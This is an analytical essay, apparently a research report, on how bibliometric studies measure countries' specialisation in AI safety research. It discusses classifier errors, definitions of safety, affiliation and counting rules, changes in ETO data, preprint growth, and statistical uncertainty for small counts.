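For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics terms. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify, from each title and abstract, whether the paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

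They tested both steps. The keywords found 90.67% of a sample of safety papers, but the sample came from the same surveys as the keywords, so the true figure is probably lower. The false-positive rate for safety was 41.3%, but it must have been lower across the whole collection, since only 12% of all papers passed the keyword filter. As with ETO's classifier, the error rate in a small test set is a poor guide to the rate in the literature. The second step did better. On 120 of the model's decisions, two human annotators agreed with each other 111 times and with the model 109 and 113 times. But those papers had already passed the keyword filter, so this check could not detect safety papers that the keywords missed.

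*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a model rather than keywords to screen all 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The screen was deliberately inclusive, because a later step could remove a wrongly kept paper but not recover a lost one. It kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second, more detailed reading confirmed 2,182 of them. A model from another developer agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. In 30 cases where the two disagreed, a human reader found 18 errors, all of them papers that the screen should have dropped. This comparison would miss papers that both models misjudged in the same way.

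*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a definition similar to Silva's and a related model on 55,794 papers. It found that 6.1% of papers in 2025 were about safety, compared with Silva's 6.4%, and both found 1.5% for 2023. This agreement shows that the method is fairly stable for a given definition, but it is weak evidence that the definition is right, because the project's three conferences are all among Silva's ten and the two lists of subfields are nearly the same.

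Agreement on which papers count as safety is much lower when the definitions differ. Silva matched 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's labels. Of the 1,882 that they had called safety, Silva's model classified only 27.3% as safety, 31.0% as reliability research, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. Of the papers they had called ethics, the model gave 81.1% the same label.

### Where the boundaries differ

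The differences follow a pattern, as the main rules of four of these studies show.

| | ETO | Toner and Acharya | Roytburg and Miller | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Included | Not searched for | Counted as ethics | Mostly counted as ethics |
| Explainability | Included | Included | Included | Included only if it gives general insight into how models work |
| Robustness of image classifiers | Included | Included | Included | Counted as reliability |
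| Governance | Practical measures included, public policy mostly not | Left out | Counted as ethics | Technical governance included, law and regulation counted as ethics |
| Privacy | Mostly left out | Not searched for | Counted as ethics | Mostly counted as ethics, but extracting data from language models included |

Changing which topics count as AI safety can change which country appears more specialised. Suppose the world consists of two countries with 1,000 AI papers each. The first has 30 papers on technical safety and 10 on fairness, and the second has 20 and 40. Their specialisation indices are 1.2 and 0.8 if fairness is excluded from safety, and 0.8 and 1.2 if it is included.

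Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research partly because the definition affects where money and attention go. According to Roytburg and Miller, some ethics researchers object that concern with human extinction draws resources away from people whom AI already harms, and some engineers answer that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Silva argues that the narrow definition determines whose harm counts, because it treats catastrophe as a safety issue and racism as a bias issue. Silva still uses that definition because it governs which risks trigger action under AI companies' own safety policies, and because the study is meant to show what the definition leaves out.

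There is also a technical argument for defining the field narrowly. A broad definition may count ordinary progress as safety research, because almost any improvement in accuracy makes a system a little more reliable. Silva therefore puts general reliability in a separate class. ETO deliberately uses a broad definition to cover many plausible ideas of safety, and warns that its figures may not describe the same body of research that users with a more specific idea of safety have in mind.

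No boundary will cleanly separate safety topics from ethics topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper in their sample up to three topics from a combined list for the two fields. Even among papers that did not engage with the other field's arguments, 28% of the topics assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list, and 17% of those assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list. It makes sense to label fairness, reliability, governance and technical safety separately and to calculate the index both with and without the disputed topics. A country that scores above 1 every time leans towards safety under all of these definitions.

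### How errors move the index

Even with an agreed boundary, mislabelled papers distort the index. The simplest case is a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate in every country. The share of a country's AI papers that it labels as safety is then:

labelled share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose that recall is 80%, the false-positive rate is 0.8%, and 2.8% of the world's AI papers concern safety. The classifier correctly labels 2.24% of all AI papers as safety research and wrongly labels another 0.78%. The total, 3.02%, is close to ETO's figure. In a country where only 0.5% of AI papers concern safety, it labels 0.40% correctly and 0.80% wrongly, so two thirds of the papers it labels as safety research are about something else. The country's index is then about 0.40 (1.20 ÷ 3.02), when it should be about 0.18 (0.5 ÷ 2.8).

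False positives have this effect because they add nearly the same amount to every country's share. The measured index is a weighted average of the true index and 1:

measured index = w + (1 − w) × true index

Here w is the false-positive rate divided by the world's labelled share, or 0.27 in the example. Every index moves 27% of the way towards 1, so countries look more alike than they are, though they keep their order and stay on the same side of 1. If a classifier had no false positives and missed a fifth of the safety papers in every country, the indexes would not change, because the loss would cancel out of the ratio. A strict classifier is therefore better than a generous one for comparing countries, as long as enough papers remain to count.

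The pull towards 1 in ETO's data could be mild or severe, depending on the false-positive rate, which is unknown. The next table is based on an assumed recall of 80% and an assumed labelled share of 3%.

| False-positive rate | True world share | Precision | Measured index if the true index is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 94% | 1.93 |
| 0.8% | 2.8% | 74% | 1.73 |
| 1.5% | 1.9% | 51% | 1.50 |
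| 2.0% | 1.3% | 34% | 1.33 |

Errors that differ between countries are more dangerous because they can push an index in either direction and across 1. For example, a small country might have a true index of 0.9, but its engineers write a lot about dependable sensors and controllers, in words that resemble those of safety research. If this doubles its false-positive rate to 1.6%, its measured index is 1.18. Another small country might have a true index of 1.2, but its safety researchers use unfamiliar terms and few of its other papers sound like safety research. With a recall of 65% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, its measured index is 0.85, which wrongly ranks it below the first country.

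Differences of this kind are likely because many of ETO's labelling rules rely on vocabulary and venue, which vary with where and how researchers publish. ETO reports precision and recall for all countries together, so readers can't tell from the published scores how large the differences are.

False positives are fairly easy to check. An analyst can read a random sample of about 200 labelled papers from each country and estimate the labels' precision for that country. ETO makes this possible by publishing its labels for the works in OpenAlex. Missed papers are much harder to find. In the example above, only about one in 170 unlabelled AI papers concerns safety, so a reader would have to go through some 1,700 to find ten. Asking a language model to reread the unlabelled papers would be an easier first step.

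### A field whose name keeps widening

Comparisons over time are also difficult because the meaning of "safety" has changed. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineering definition of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as the anxiety or dependence that a chatbot may cause. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the change is progress, but attribute it largely to AI's ability to cause harms that older machines could not.

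A keyword count rises when authors start to describe familiar work as safety research, even if nobody changes what they study. The index barely moves if authors everywhere adopt the word at the same rate, but it overstates specialisation in countries where authors adopt it earlier, whether to follow fashion or to attract funding.

A fixed definition prevents this but goes out of date. The vocabulary in ETO's rules apparently dates from 2023, when the Research Almanac opened, and a classifier trained on it may miss topics that have grown since. Suppose a small country with a true index of 1.5 moves into those topics early, so that the classifier finds only 65% of its safety papers instead of 80%. With the error rates used above, its measured index falls from 1.37 to 1.16, even though its researchers devote as much effort to safety as before. Some of ETO's rules also use the year of publication.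 If the trained model learned to associate recent dates with safety research, part of the measured growth is an artifact of publication dates.

Language models make it easy to apply today's definition to papers from every year, but the counts for past years then depend on where that definition draws the boundary of safety research. In Silva's data, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 concern interpretability and related ways of understanding models. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, adversarial robustness was the largest area until 2023. The most likely reason for the difference is that Silva's rules put the robustness of image classifiers, which dominated early work, in another class.

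The same project finds only 9 safety papers among the 2,701 that its three conferences accepted in 2019. Toner and Acharya, writing less than three years later, counted 6,154 papers in their robustness clusters, which had begun growing quickly around 2017. Their clusters cover many more venues, but much of the gap must come from how they define safety research. A country that did a lot of the early robustness work would have a high index for 2019 under Toner and Acharya's definition, but might have an index of zero under the project's newer one.

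## Assigning papers to countries and institutions

To calculate a country's index, an analyst has to know which safety papers come from that country. Usually the only evidence is the affiliation listed beneath each author's name, which programs convert into an organisation and then a country.

Suppose an interpretability paper has three authors. Two give their addresses as "UT Austin, TX" and "University of Texas at Austin, USA", and the third gives "Tsinghua Univ., Beijing". ETO collects these addresses from its sources and runs them through a matching program, which should recognise that the first two refer to the same university. The program then looks up each university in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open register that gives every listed organisation an identifier and a country. If an organisation isn't listed, the program tries to infer its country by other means and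 leaves the country blank if that fails. Finally, ETO merges country spellings such as "USA" and "U.S.", then adds one article to the totals of both universities and both countries.

ETO uses "country" for any place with its own code in the international standard for country names. Hong Kong has one, so its papers can appear separately from China's.

Most errors arise in matching the address to an organisation. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, examined papers from 200 German institutions in 639 leading journals. They chose journals with almost the same number of papers in OpenAlex and Scopus, a commercial database, so that differences between institutions would mostly reflect the affiliation data. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, partly because some affiliations were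 missing. The two databases still ranked the institutions in nearly the same order, but the gap varied between fields and publishers. The variation between fields matters for a specialisation index, which compares one field with another.

The databases also differ in which units they count as part of an institution. ETO does not group subordinate units under their parent organisations. Scopus lists 202,000 documents under the main entry for the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and 239,000, or 18% more, when its subordinate units are included. A university hospital may publish many AI papers on medical images but few on safety, so including it would lower the university's index for AI safety.

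### Full and fractional counting

The paper from Texas and Beijing has two American authors and one Chinese author. If the Chinese author is listed last, common counting rules credit the paper as follows.

| Rule | United States | China | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by country | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
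| Last author only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ETO uses full counting for both countries and organisations, and an article counts once for each country, however many of its authors are based there. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, divides the credit for each paper among its authors and calls this method, fractional counting, the gold standard. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026), a study of the research behind patents, assigns each paper only to the last author's country.

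Full counting shows how many papers a country took part in. Fractional counting estimates how much of the work its researchers did, on the doubtful assumption that all authors contributed equally. It is also more sensitive to errors in the records. Suppose one of the Texan authors also has a post at Tsinghua. Splitting that author's third of the paper between the two universities gives each country half the paper. If the database records only the Tsinghua post, China gets two thirds. Full counting gives each country one paper in both cases. As Hung notes, how such authors are counted depends on how OpenAlex handled each record, which may not be consistent.

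Full counting can also distort the specialisation index. Under fractional counting, the average of countries' indices, weighted by their shares of the world's AI papers, is 1 if every paper has a country. This doesn't hold under full counting, because it credits joint papers more than once. Suppose two countries produce all of the world's 100 AI papers, 10 of them on safety. Working alone, each country publishes 45 papers on other subjects and 3 on safety, and they write the other 4 safety papers together. Full counting credits each country with 52 papers, 7 of them on safety, which gives both an index of about 1.35. Fractional counting gives both an index of 1.

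| | Safety papers of each country | AI papers of each country | Safety as a share of AI papers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 7 | 52 | 13.5% | 1.35 |
| Fractional counting | 5 | 50 | 10% | 1 |

With full counting, both countries appear to specialise in AI safety, even though they are the only two countries being compared. The weighted indices add up to 1.4 because ten safety papers produce fourteen national credits. In general, full counting raises indices if researchers collaborate across borders more often on safety than on other AI subjects, and lowers them if they do so less often.

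The simplest remedy is to use the sum of all national counts as the world total for both safety and AI. In the example, this gives (7 ÷ 52) ÷ (14 ÷ 104) = 1. This method works only if the counts for every country are available, but ETO's public tables list only the ten largest producers.

### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO has published three figures for the American share of AI safety articles. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017–2022, the ETO update that followed covers 2018–2023, and ETO's current tables cover 2019–2024. Multiplying the rounded world totals by the American shares gives the approximate number of American articles for the two earlier periods.

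| Period | AI safety articles worldwide | American share | American articles | American share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 30% |

Most of the United States' decline in the table, where it loses almost half of its share in two years, cannot be a real trend. The periods overlap heavily, and moving from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 only replaces 2018 with 2024. If ETO's data had otherwise stayed the same, the fall of about 1,700 American articles would mean that Americans published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Judging by ETO's total and growth rate for the period, the whole world published only some 3,000 to 5,000 in 2018, so American safety research would have almost stopped. ETO's current table instead shows it growing by 66%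 between 2019 and 2024.

So most of the fall must come from changes in the data. At that growth rate, the current data would contain about 10,700 American articles for 2018–2023, a fifth fewer than the 13,500 implied by the earlier release.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a large revision of its corpus, which the change log dates to August 2025. ETO had relied mainly on affiliations cleaned by its data suppliers. It replaced them with its own matching system, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organisational ones. ETO warned that some counts would still fall because the new system had corrected countries and affiliations. It did not say which countries' counts fell most.

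In the same revision, ETO dropped the Web of Science, which removed about 7% of its publications. It found the loss fairly uniform across regions and fields, so national shares should have changed little. Even if 7% of the 45,000 safety articles had disappeared and all the lost articles had been American, the American share would have dropped only from 30% to 25%, which does not explain the whole fall to 21%. The new affiliation system is the more likely cause of the rest, though ETO also updated other parts of its corpus.

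The earlier fall from 40% to 30% is harder to explain. The world total rose by 15,000 articles, but the American total rose by only 1,500, about 10% of the increase. The figures for 2018–2023 probably predate the August 2025 revision, and the change log lists only new subjects between November 2023 and that revision. ETO warns that its two most recent years can have substantial gaps, so articles from 2023 may have entered the corpus before their affiliations were complete.

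Some of the decline is real, because safety research has grown faster in other countries. ETO's current table gives growth rates for the ten largest producers. If their growth was steady, the American share of their combined articles fell from about 44% in 2017–2022 to 37% in 2019–2024, a relative fall of 16%. A relative fall of that size would have taken the old 40% down to 34%, or the share in the revised data from 25% to 21%. By this estimate, four to six of the nineteen points are real. Rapid growth outside the ten would make the real part somewhat larger.

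The American share of all AI articles also changed between releases. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* put it at 18% for 2017–2022, and the observatory's current page on AI puts it at 14% for 2019–2024. Both shares in an index therefore have to come from the same release.

| | Divided by 18% (earlier release) | Divided by 14% (current release) |
|---|---|---|
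| 40% of safety articles (earlier release) | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 21% of safety articles (current release) | 1.2 | 1.5 |

An analyst who combined a safety share from one release with an AI share from the other could get an American index as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.9. Shares from the same release give 2.2 or 1.5, depending on the release. Both values indicate that American research leans towards safety, but the difference between them is poor evidence of a trend. Taking both shares from one release cancels errors that affect all of a country's AI papers equally. But the American share of safety articles fell by almost half between releases, while its share of all AI articles fell by about a fifth, so the revision may have affected safety articles more than others.

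Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on ETO's corpus, which is closed for licensing reasons. They could combine ETO's public safety labels with OpenAlex's country data to see whether the American share in the combined data is closer to 40% or 21%.

### Papers that count for no country

ETO includes articles without a known affiliation in its world total but assigns them to no country. There seem to be many such articles. The counts for the ten largest producers add up to 31,796 safety articles, out of about 56,000 worldwide. Making up the difference would take about 26 more countries as productive as Japan, which ranks tenth. That is implausible, especially since full counting counts a joint article once for each country involved.

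Missing affiliations do not necessarily distort the index. If ETO knows the country of 70% of a country's safety papers and 70% of its AI papers, both of its shares shrink in proportion and the index is unchanged. When the two percentages differ:

measured index = true index × (known share of the country's safety papers ÷ known share of its AI papers)

A country with a true index of 1.2 would score 0.9 if its affiliations were known for 60% of its safety papers and 80% of its AI papers.

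The completeness of country and institution data varies widely between kinds of papers. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) reports that more than 60% of OpenAlex works from each year between 2000 and 2005 have no country. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* found a country for 70% of papers linked to patents, but for 95% of those on the shortest routes from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to a patent. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found institutions missing for only 2.8% of first authors in a sample tied to PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for AI safety by country. If preprints and workshop papers have less complete records than journal papers, countries whose safety researchers favour them will have indices that are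 too low.

### Papers outside the databases

Work published only in Chinese is the largest known gap by language. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, compared OpenAlex with a Chinese database for 1,987 core journals published in Chinese. OpenAlex covered 37% of the journals and held 24% of the articles in the journals it covered. If the journals are of similar size, OpenAlex has about one in eleven of all the articles. More than 94% of the articles it held came from Microsoft Academic Graph, the older dataset that OpenAlex replaced, so coverage has not improved much since 2021. Author affiliations were often missing even when the article was present. ETO once had better access to Chinese journals, but it has lost that access, as have many other organisations outside China.

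These gaps reduce China's totals for both safety and AI research. They distort its index only if the missing papers contain a different proportion of safety research from the English ones. Chinese researchers might write in English on subjects that interest foreign colleagues, such as attacks on language models, and in Chinese on industrial applications. The English papers would then exaggerate how much Chinese AI research concerns safety. But work on domestic safety standards may appear mostly in Chinese, and leaving it out would make China's index too low. The published counts can't show whether the proportions differ, but reading a few hundred AI papers from Chinese journals would help to find out.

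Counts of papers also leave out reports and posts published only on company websites and forums. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* is a forum post, so a search of journals and preprints would normally miss it. This gap probably most affects the United States and Britain, where several of the leading laboratories work, and independent researchers who have no institution to name.

Hung suggests that America's share of AI publications has fallen partly because researchers have moved to companies, whose output is less likely to reach OpenAlex. This reduces American totals but could increase the American index for safety, because companies have commercial reasons to hide their methods for building better models and fewer reasons to hide their safety research. Suppose a company completes 100 projects in a year, 10 of them on safety, and publishes all the safety work but only 20 of the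 other 90 projects. Safety then makes up a third of its published research but only a tenth of all its research. With a world average of 3%, its index would be 11 instead of 3.3. A company's high index may therefore reflect what it chooses to publish more than what its staff work on.

### Multinational firms

Multinational companies complicate the national totals because they may do research outside their home country. ETO's table of companies gives each firm one country, so Google's articles appear under the United States and Robert Bosch's under Germany. ETO's national totals instead follow the organisation named on the paper. An article from a London laboratory should count for the United Kingdom if the program recognises a British organisation, but it may count for the United States if the author gives only "Google" as an affiliation.

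ETO gives "Google UK" and "Google Cloud Services" as examples of names that its program has to reconcile. Merging them produces a better total for Google but can lose the information that some of its authors work in Britain. Keeping them separate preserves that information but splits the company's output among several entries.

The choice can matter a lot for a small country. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI papers and 30 of them are on safety, the same 3% share as worldwide. A foreign company's laboratory in the country publishes another 100, 20 of them on safety.

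| | AI papers | Safety papers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory credited to headquarters | 1,000 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Laboratory credited to its location | 1,100 | 50 | 1.5 |

If a company's home country is large, assigning the laboratory's papers to it would barely change its index. For a country with 10,000 AI papers, including 300 on safety, the index would rise from 1.0 to 1.06.

Assigning a company's papers to the country where its laboratory is located works better for a government that wants to know which skills are available locally, since the laboratory's staff can teach, change jobs or found companies there. The country of the parent company's headquarters is more relevant to who controls the research, because the parent company can close the laboratory or give it other work. Analysts could calculate the index both ways for the few countries where foreign companies do much of the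 safety research.

### Preprints and the arXiv limit

Preprint counts have become harder to interpret because AI tools make papers much quicker to write. One of ETO's five sources is arXiv, the largest preprint server. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv announced that it had received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. According to arXiv statements quoted by Gault (2026), moderators were seeing genuine research done faster, but also more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors dividing one study into several articles.

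Gault reports that computer science submissions have grown sixfold in two years. Avasthi (2026) applies the figure only to arXiv's AI category, which is much more plausible. Computer science is arXiv's largest field, but if other subjects did not shrink, it could have grown sixfold only if it had supplied less than a fifth of submissions in 2024. The comparison base for AI safety is therefore growing much faster than arXiv as a whole.

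Extra papers change the index when they are unevenly spread. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* states its main finding in its title, so the growth probably differs by country. Suppose a country with an index of 1 has 1,000 AI papers, 30 of them on safety, and its researchers use AI tools to write 500 more on other subjects. Safety's share of its papers falls from 3% to 2%. If the world average stays at 3%, the country's index falls to 0.67, although nobody has done less safety research. If the extra papers are mainly about safety, the index rises, even if they contribute little.

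On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, according to Avasthi. But the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so large collaborations can have different members submit, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Researchers who work alone can't do this, so the limit may reduce the paper counts of independent researchers and small groups more than those of large laboratories.

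Submissions kept growing in the first month of the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Only very productive submitters reach two papers a month, and some of them may have delayed papers to later months or had co-authors submit them.

Earlier restrictions may affect safety research more directly. About a year before the limit, arXiv began accepting computer science review articles and position papers only after peer review. The Decoder notes that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, though moderators had let them in at their discretion, and that the change did not affect ordinary research on the social effects of technology. Arguments about AI risk often take the form of position papers, so the rule could lower a keyword count of safety papers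 on arXiv even if researchers wrote as many as before. ETO's count should change less, because its definition already excludes research agendas.

ETO's current figures end in 2024, before these restrictions and most of the recent surge. For later years, analysts could calculate the index twice, once with preprints included and once with only the papers that conferences and journals have accepted. Reviewers struggle with the number of submissions and miss some thin papers, but peer review still limits how far a country can change its index by uploading more files.

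## Uncertainty when counts are small and the field grows fast

Even if every paper is labelled correctly and assigned to the right country, a small country's index can be far from 1 by chance. If a country has only one safety paper, one doctoral student who chooses interpretability over computer vision can double its count, while the same choice would barely change a count of a thousand.

### Why small producers fill both ends of a ranking

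If researchers in every country were equally inclined to write about safety, every true index would be 1, but actual counts would still scatter around the number expected at the world's rate. If papers were also independent, the standard deviation of the index (its typical distance from 1) would be one divided by the square root of the expected number.

| Safety papers expected | Standard deviation of the index | Chance of an index of 0.5 or less | Chance of an index of 2 or more |
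|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 22% | 19% |
| 15 | 0.26 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 150 | 0.08 | almost none | almost none |

Among twenty countries of the smallest size, about four would score 2 or more, and four or five would have no safety papers and score 0. Ranking by the index would therefore put small countries at both the top and the bottom, even though no country specialises in safety research or neglects it.

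In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) describes the same effect in other fields. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, and so are the counties with the highest. Wainer and Harris Zwerling also compared reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest (3% of the total), four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Nine of the 50 worst were also among the 50 smallest. Foundations that had noticed only the good small schools paid to split up large ones.

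Riggan, Manton and colleagues (1991) warn that uncertainty in local disease rates biases decisions about environmental clean-ups towards the smallest populations, where extreme rates are most likely to arise by chance. A funder who picks countries from the top of an AI safety ranking could make the same mistake.

*The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that economists use a yes-or-no cut-off at 1 partly because the ratio varies more for small economies and small markets. But chance still affects which side of the cut-off a small country falls on. For example, if a country would publish 1.5 papers at the world's rate and its true ratio is 0.7, it still has a 28% chance of publishing two or more and so counting as specialised.

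### How wide the interval is

If 3% of AI papers worldwide concern safety, a country with 500 AI papers would have 15 safety papers at the world rate. If it has 22, its index is 22/15, or 1.47.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when many papers each have a small chance of being about safety. It also shows which long-run averages could plausibly have produced 22 papers. A country that averaged 13.8 would publish 22 or more only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 33.3 would publish 22 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by 15 gives a 95% interval for the index of about 0.9 to 2.2. The interval includes 1, so the country may not specialise in safety.

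In a subfield a tenth the size, the country would be expected to have 1.5 papers at the world's rate. If it has 4, its index is much higher, at 2.7, but the interval runs from about 0.7 to 6.8. If it has none, its index is 0 and the interval reaches 2.5, so even an index of 0 is weak evidence of neglect.

The relative width of the interval depends only on the number of papers found, so one table serves for any country or institution.

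| Safety papers found | Multiply the index by this for the lower limit | Multiply the index by this for the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.84 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Chance has little effect on the counts for the largest producers. The Research Almanac's 11,829 American articles give a margin of error of about 2% either way, and its 931 Japanese articles give about 6%. These margins exclude mistakes in labels and affiliations, which can easily be larger. Counting more papers narrows the margins but does not correct those mistakes.

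Simpler formulas work badly for small counts. *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* (Beyene and Moineddin, 2005) compared three methods for the same index, which geographers call the location quotient. In simulated areas of 50 to 80 people where the outcome was rare, two of the methods produced lower limits below zero, which is impossible for a ratio of counts. The methods agreed closely on real data about visits to specialists in 44 Ontario districts, where most counts were in the hundreds or thousands, though seven districts still had intervals that included 1.

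When a database contains all of a country's recorded papers, the share of last year's papers that concerned safety can be calculated exactly. If 22 out of 500 did, the share is 4.4%. But a funder usually wants to know how strongly researchers there lean towards safety and what they are likely to do next. Last year's count is uncertain evidence of both, because the same researchers could have produced a different count.

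### Papers from the same group

The Poisson interval assumes that each paper is an independent event. Schubert and Grupp (2009) make the same assumption in *Tests and confidence intervals for a class of scientometric, technological and economic specialisation ratios* and call it "very strong", since it ignores every economic reason for activity to cluster. Papers on AI safety also cluster. A laboratory that hires a safety researcher may publish five related papers from one grant, and without that grant it would have published none of them.

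van Dam, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2020), in *An information-theoretic approach to the analysis of location and co-location patterns*, suggest counting at the level where somebody decides on a location, which for industry might be the factory rather than the employee. The nearest equivalent in research is the group. If the country's 22 safety papers came from 11 groups with two papers each, the evidence consists of 11 events, and the interval for the index widens from 0.9–2.2 to 0.7–2.6. If one laboratory wrote 12 of the papers and the other ten had nothing to do with one another, a rough calculation gives 0.5 to 4.4. True intervals are therefore wider than the published formulas suggest, and sometimes much wider.

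### Minimum counts, pooled years and resampling

The simplest remedy is to leave out small producers by setting a minimum number of papers. The minimum should apply to the number expected, not the number found. If the world's rate predicts 1.5 papers in a subfield for a small country, and an analyst lists only countries with at least three, any such country on the list has an index of 2 or more, because the rule has removed the others. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), a study of where researchers took up deep learning, avoids this problem in its regressions by keeping only the quarter of regions with the most arXiv papers of all kinds. But a minimum often excludes the countries a funder hopes to discover. Requiring 15 expected papers removes countries with fewer than 500 AI papers from a ranking for AI safety, and countries with fewer than 5,000 from a ranking for a subfield a tenth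 the size.

Pooling several years of papers reduces the uncertainty. If a country publishes 22 papers a year against 15 expected, after four years it has 88 against 60, and the interval for the ratio of actual to expected papers narrows to 1.2–1.8, roughly half its one-year width. The gain is smaller if the same few groups write the papers each year, since another year from the same laboratory is only partly new evidence.

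Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. A computer draws 500 papers at random from the country's 500, putting each one back before the next draw, so some papers appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the index, repeats the procedure thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. For the country with 22 safety papers, this range is about 0.9 to 2.1, close to the Poisson interval.

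Schubert and Grupp recommend the bootstrap for small samples and consider their formula adequate when there are more than 200 items in total and more than 15 for each country. They illustrated the formula with patents in four broad classes, and these thresholds are too lenient for a rare subject. A country with 500 AI papers meets them easily even if only four of those papers concern interpretability. The bootstrap also has a weakness with rare subjects, because a country with no safety papers has none in any resample and gets an interval from 0 to 0. Its main advantage for AI safety is that it can resample whole research groups instead of single papers, which accounts for clustering if there are more than a handful of groups.

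### Shrinking the index towards one

Shrinkage moves a country's index toward a typical value. Wainer credits the principle to Kelley's equation, which places the best estimate of a true value between the observed value and the group average. Statisticians use shrinkage for counties and other small areas. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) explains that direct estimates for such areas are usually unreliable.

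A simple version for the specialisation index is:

shrunken index = (papers found + k) ÷ (papers expected + k)

The number k sets a prior, which is an assumption, made before looking at any particular country, about how much countries' true indices differ. It works like adding k papers to both a country's observed count and its expected count. Setting k = 4 assumes that true indices average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 95% of them lie between 0.3 and 2.2. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, uses a much weaker correction, k = 0.5, to find side effects that doctors and patients report unusually often.

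| Papers found | Papers expected | Plain index | k = 0.5 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| 22 | 15 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 220 | 150 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

With k = 4, shrinkage lowers the subfield's index from 2.67 to 1.45, because the four papers supply only 27% of the estimate and the prior supplies the rest. The 95% range narrows from 0.7 to 6.8 before shrinkage to about 0.6 to 2.6 after it. For the country with 22 papers, the data supply 79% of the estimate, so its index hardly changes, and its range after shrinkage is 0.9 to 1.9.

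The choice of k affects the ranking. The subfield with four papers ranks above the field with 22 when k is 4, but below it when k is 10. Analysts can estimate k from the data. If the indices of many countries, each with about 15 expected papers, have a variance of 0.32, luck accounts for 1 ÷ 15, or 0.07, of that variance. The remaining 0.25 reflects real differences, so k is 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4.

Some priors distort the index. Van Dam and colleagues add one imaginary observation to every combination of place and activity, mainly to avoid zero counts when they take logarithms. This makes little difference in their example, employment in American cities, because the numbers are so large. If AI papers were sorted into a rare subfield and everything else, the same rule would add one paper to each category. The country with 4 subfield papers out of 500 would then have 5 out of 502, and its index would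 rise from 2.7 to about 3.3, further from 1. To avoid this, the added papers have to be in proportion to the expected numbers.

Shrinkage also understates how specialised real specialists are. If a small country has a true index of 3 and the world's rate predicts 1.5 papers, it would average 4.5 papers, but its shrunken index would average only 1.5. Norén and colleagues argue that shrinkage protects against spurious patterns when expected counts are low, and that protection seems worth the loss in a ranking. A funder looking for promising small groups should also see the plain counts.

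### The cost of many comparisons

An analyst who compares 50 countries in 5 subfields has 250 indices to test. Even if every true index were 1, about 12 would look unusual at the 5% level by chance, and an article about the most extreme few could be reporting only these chance results.

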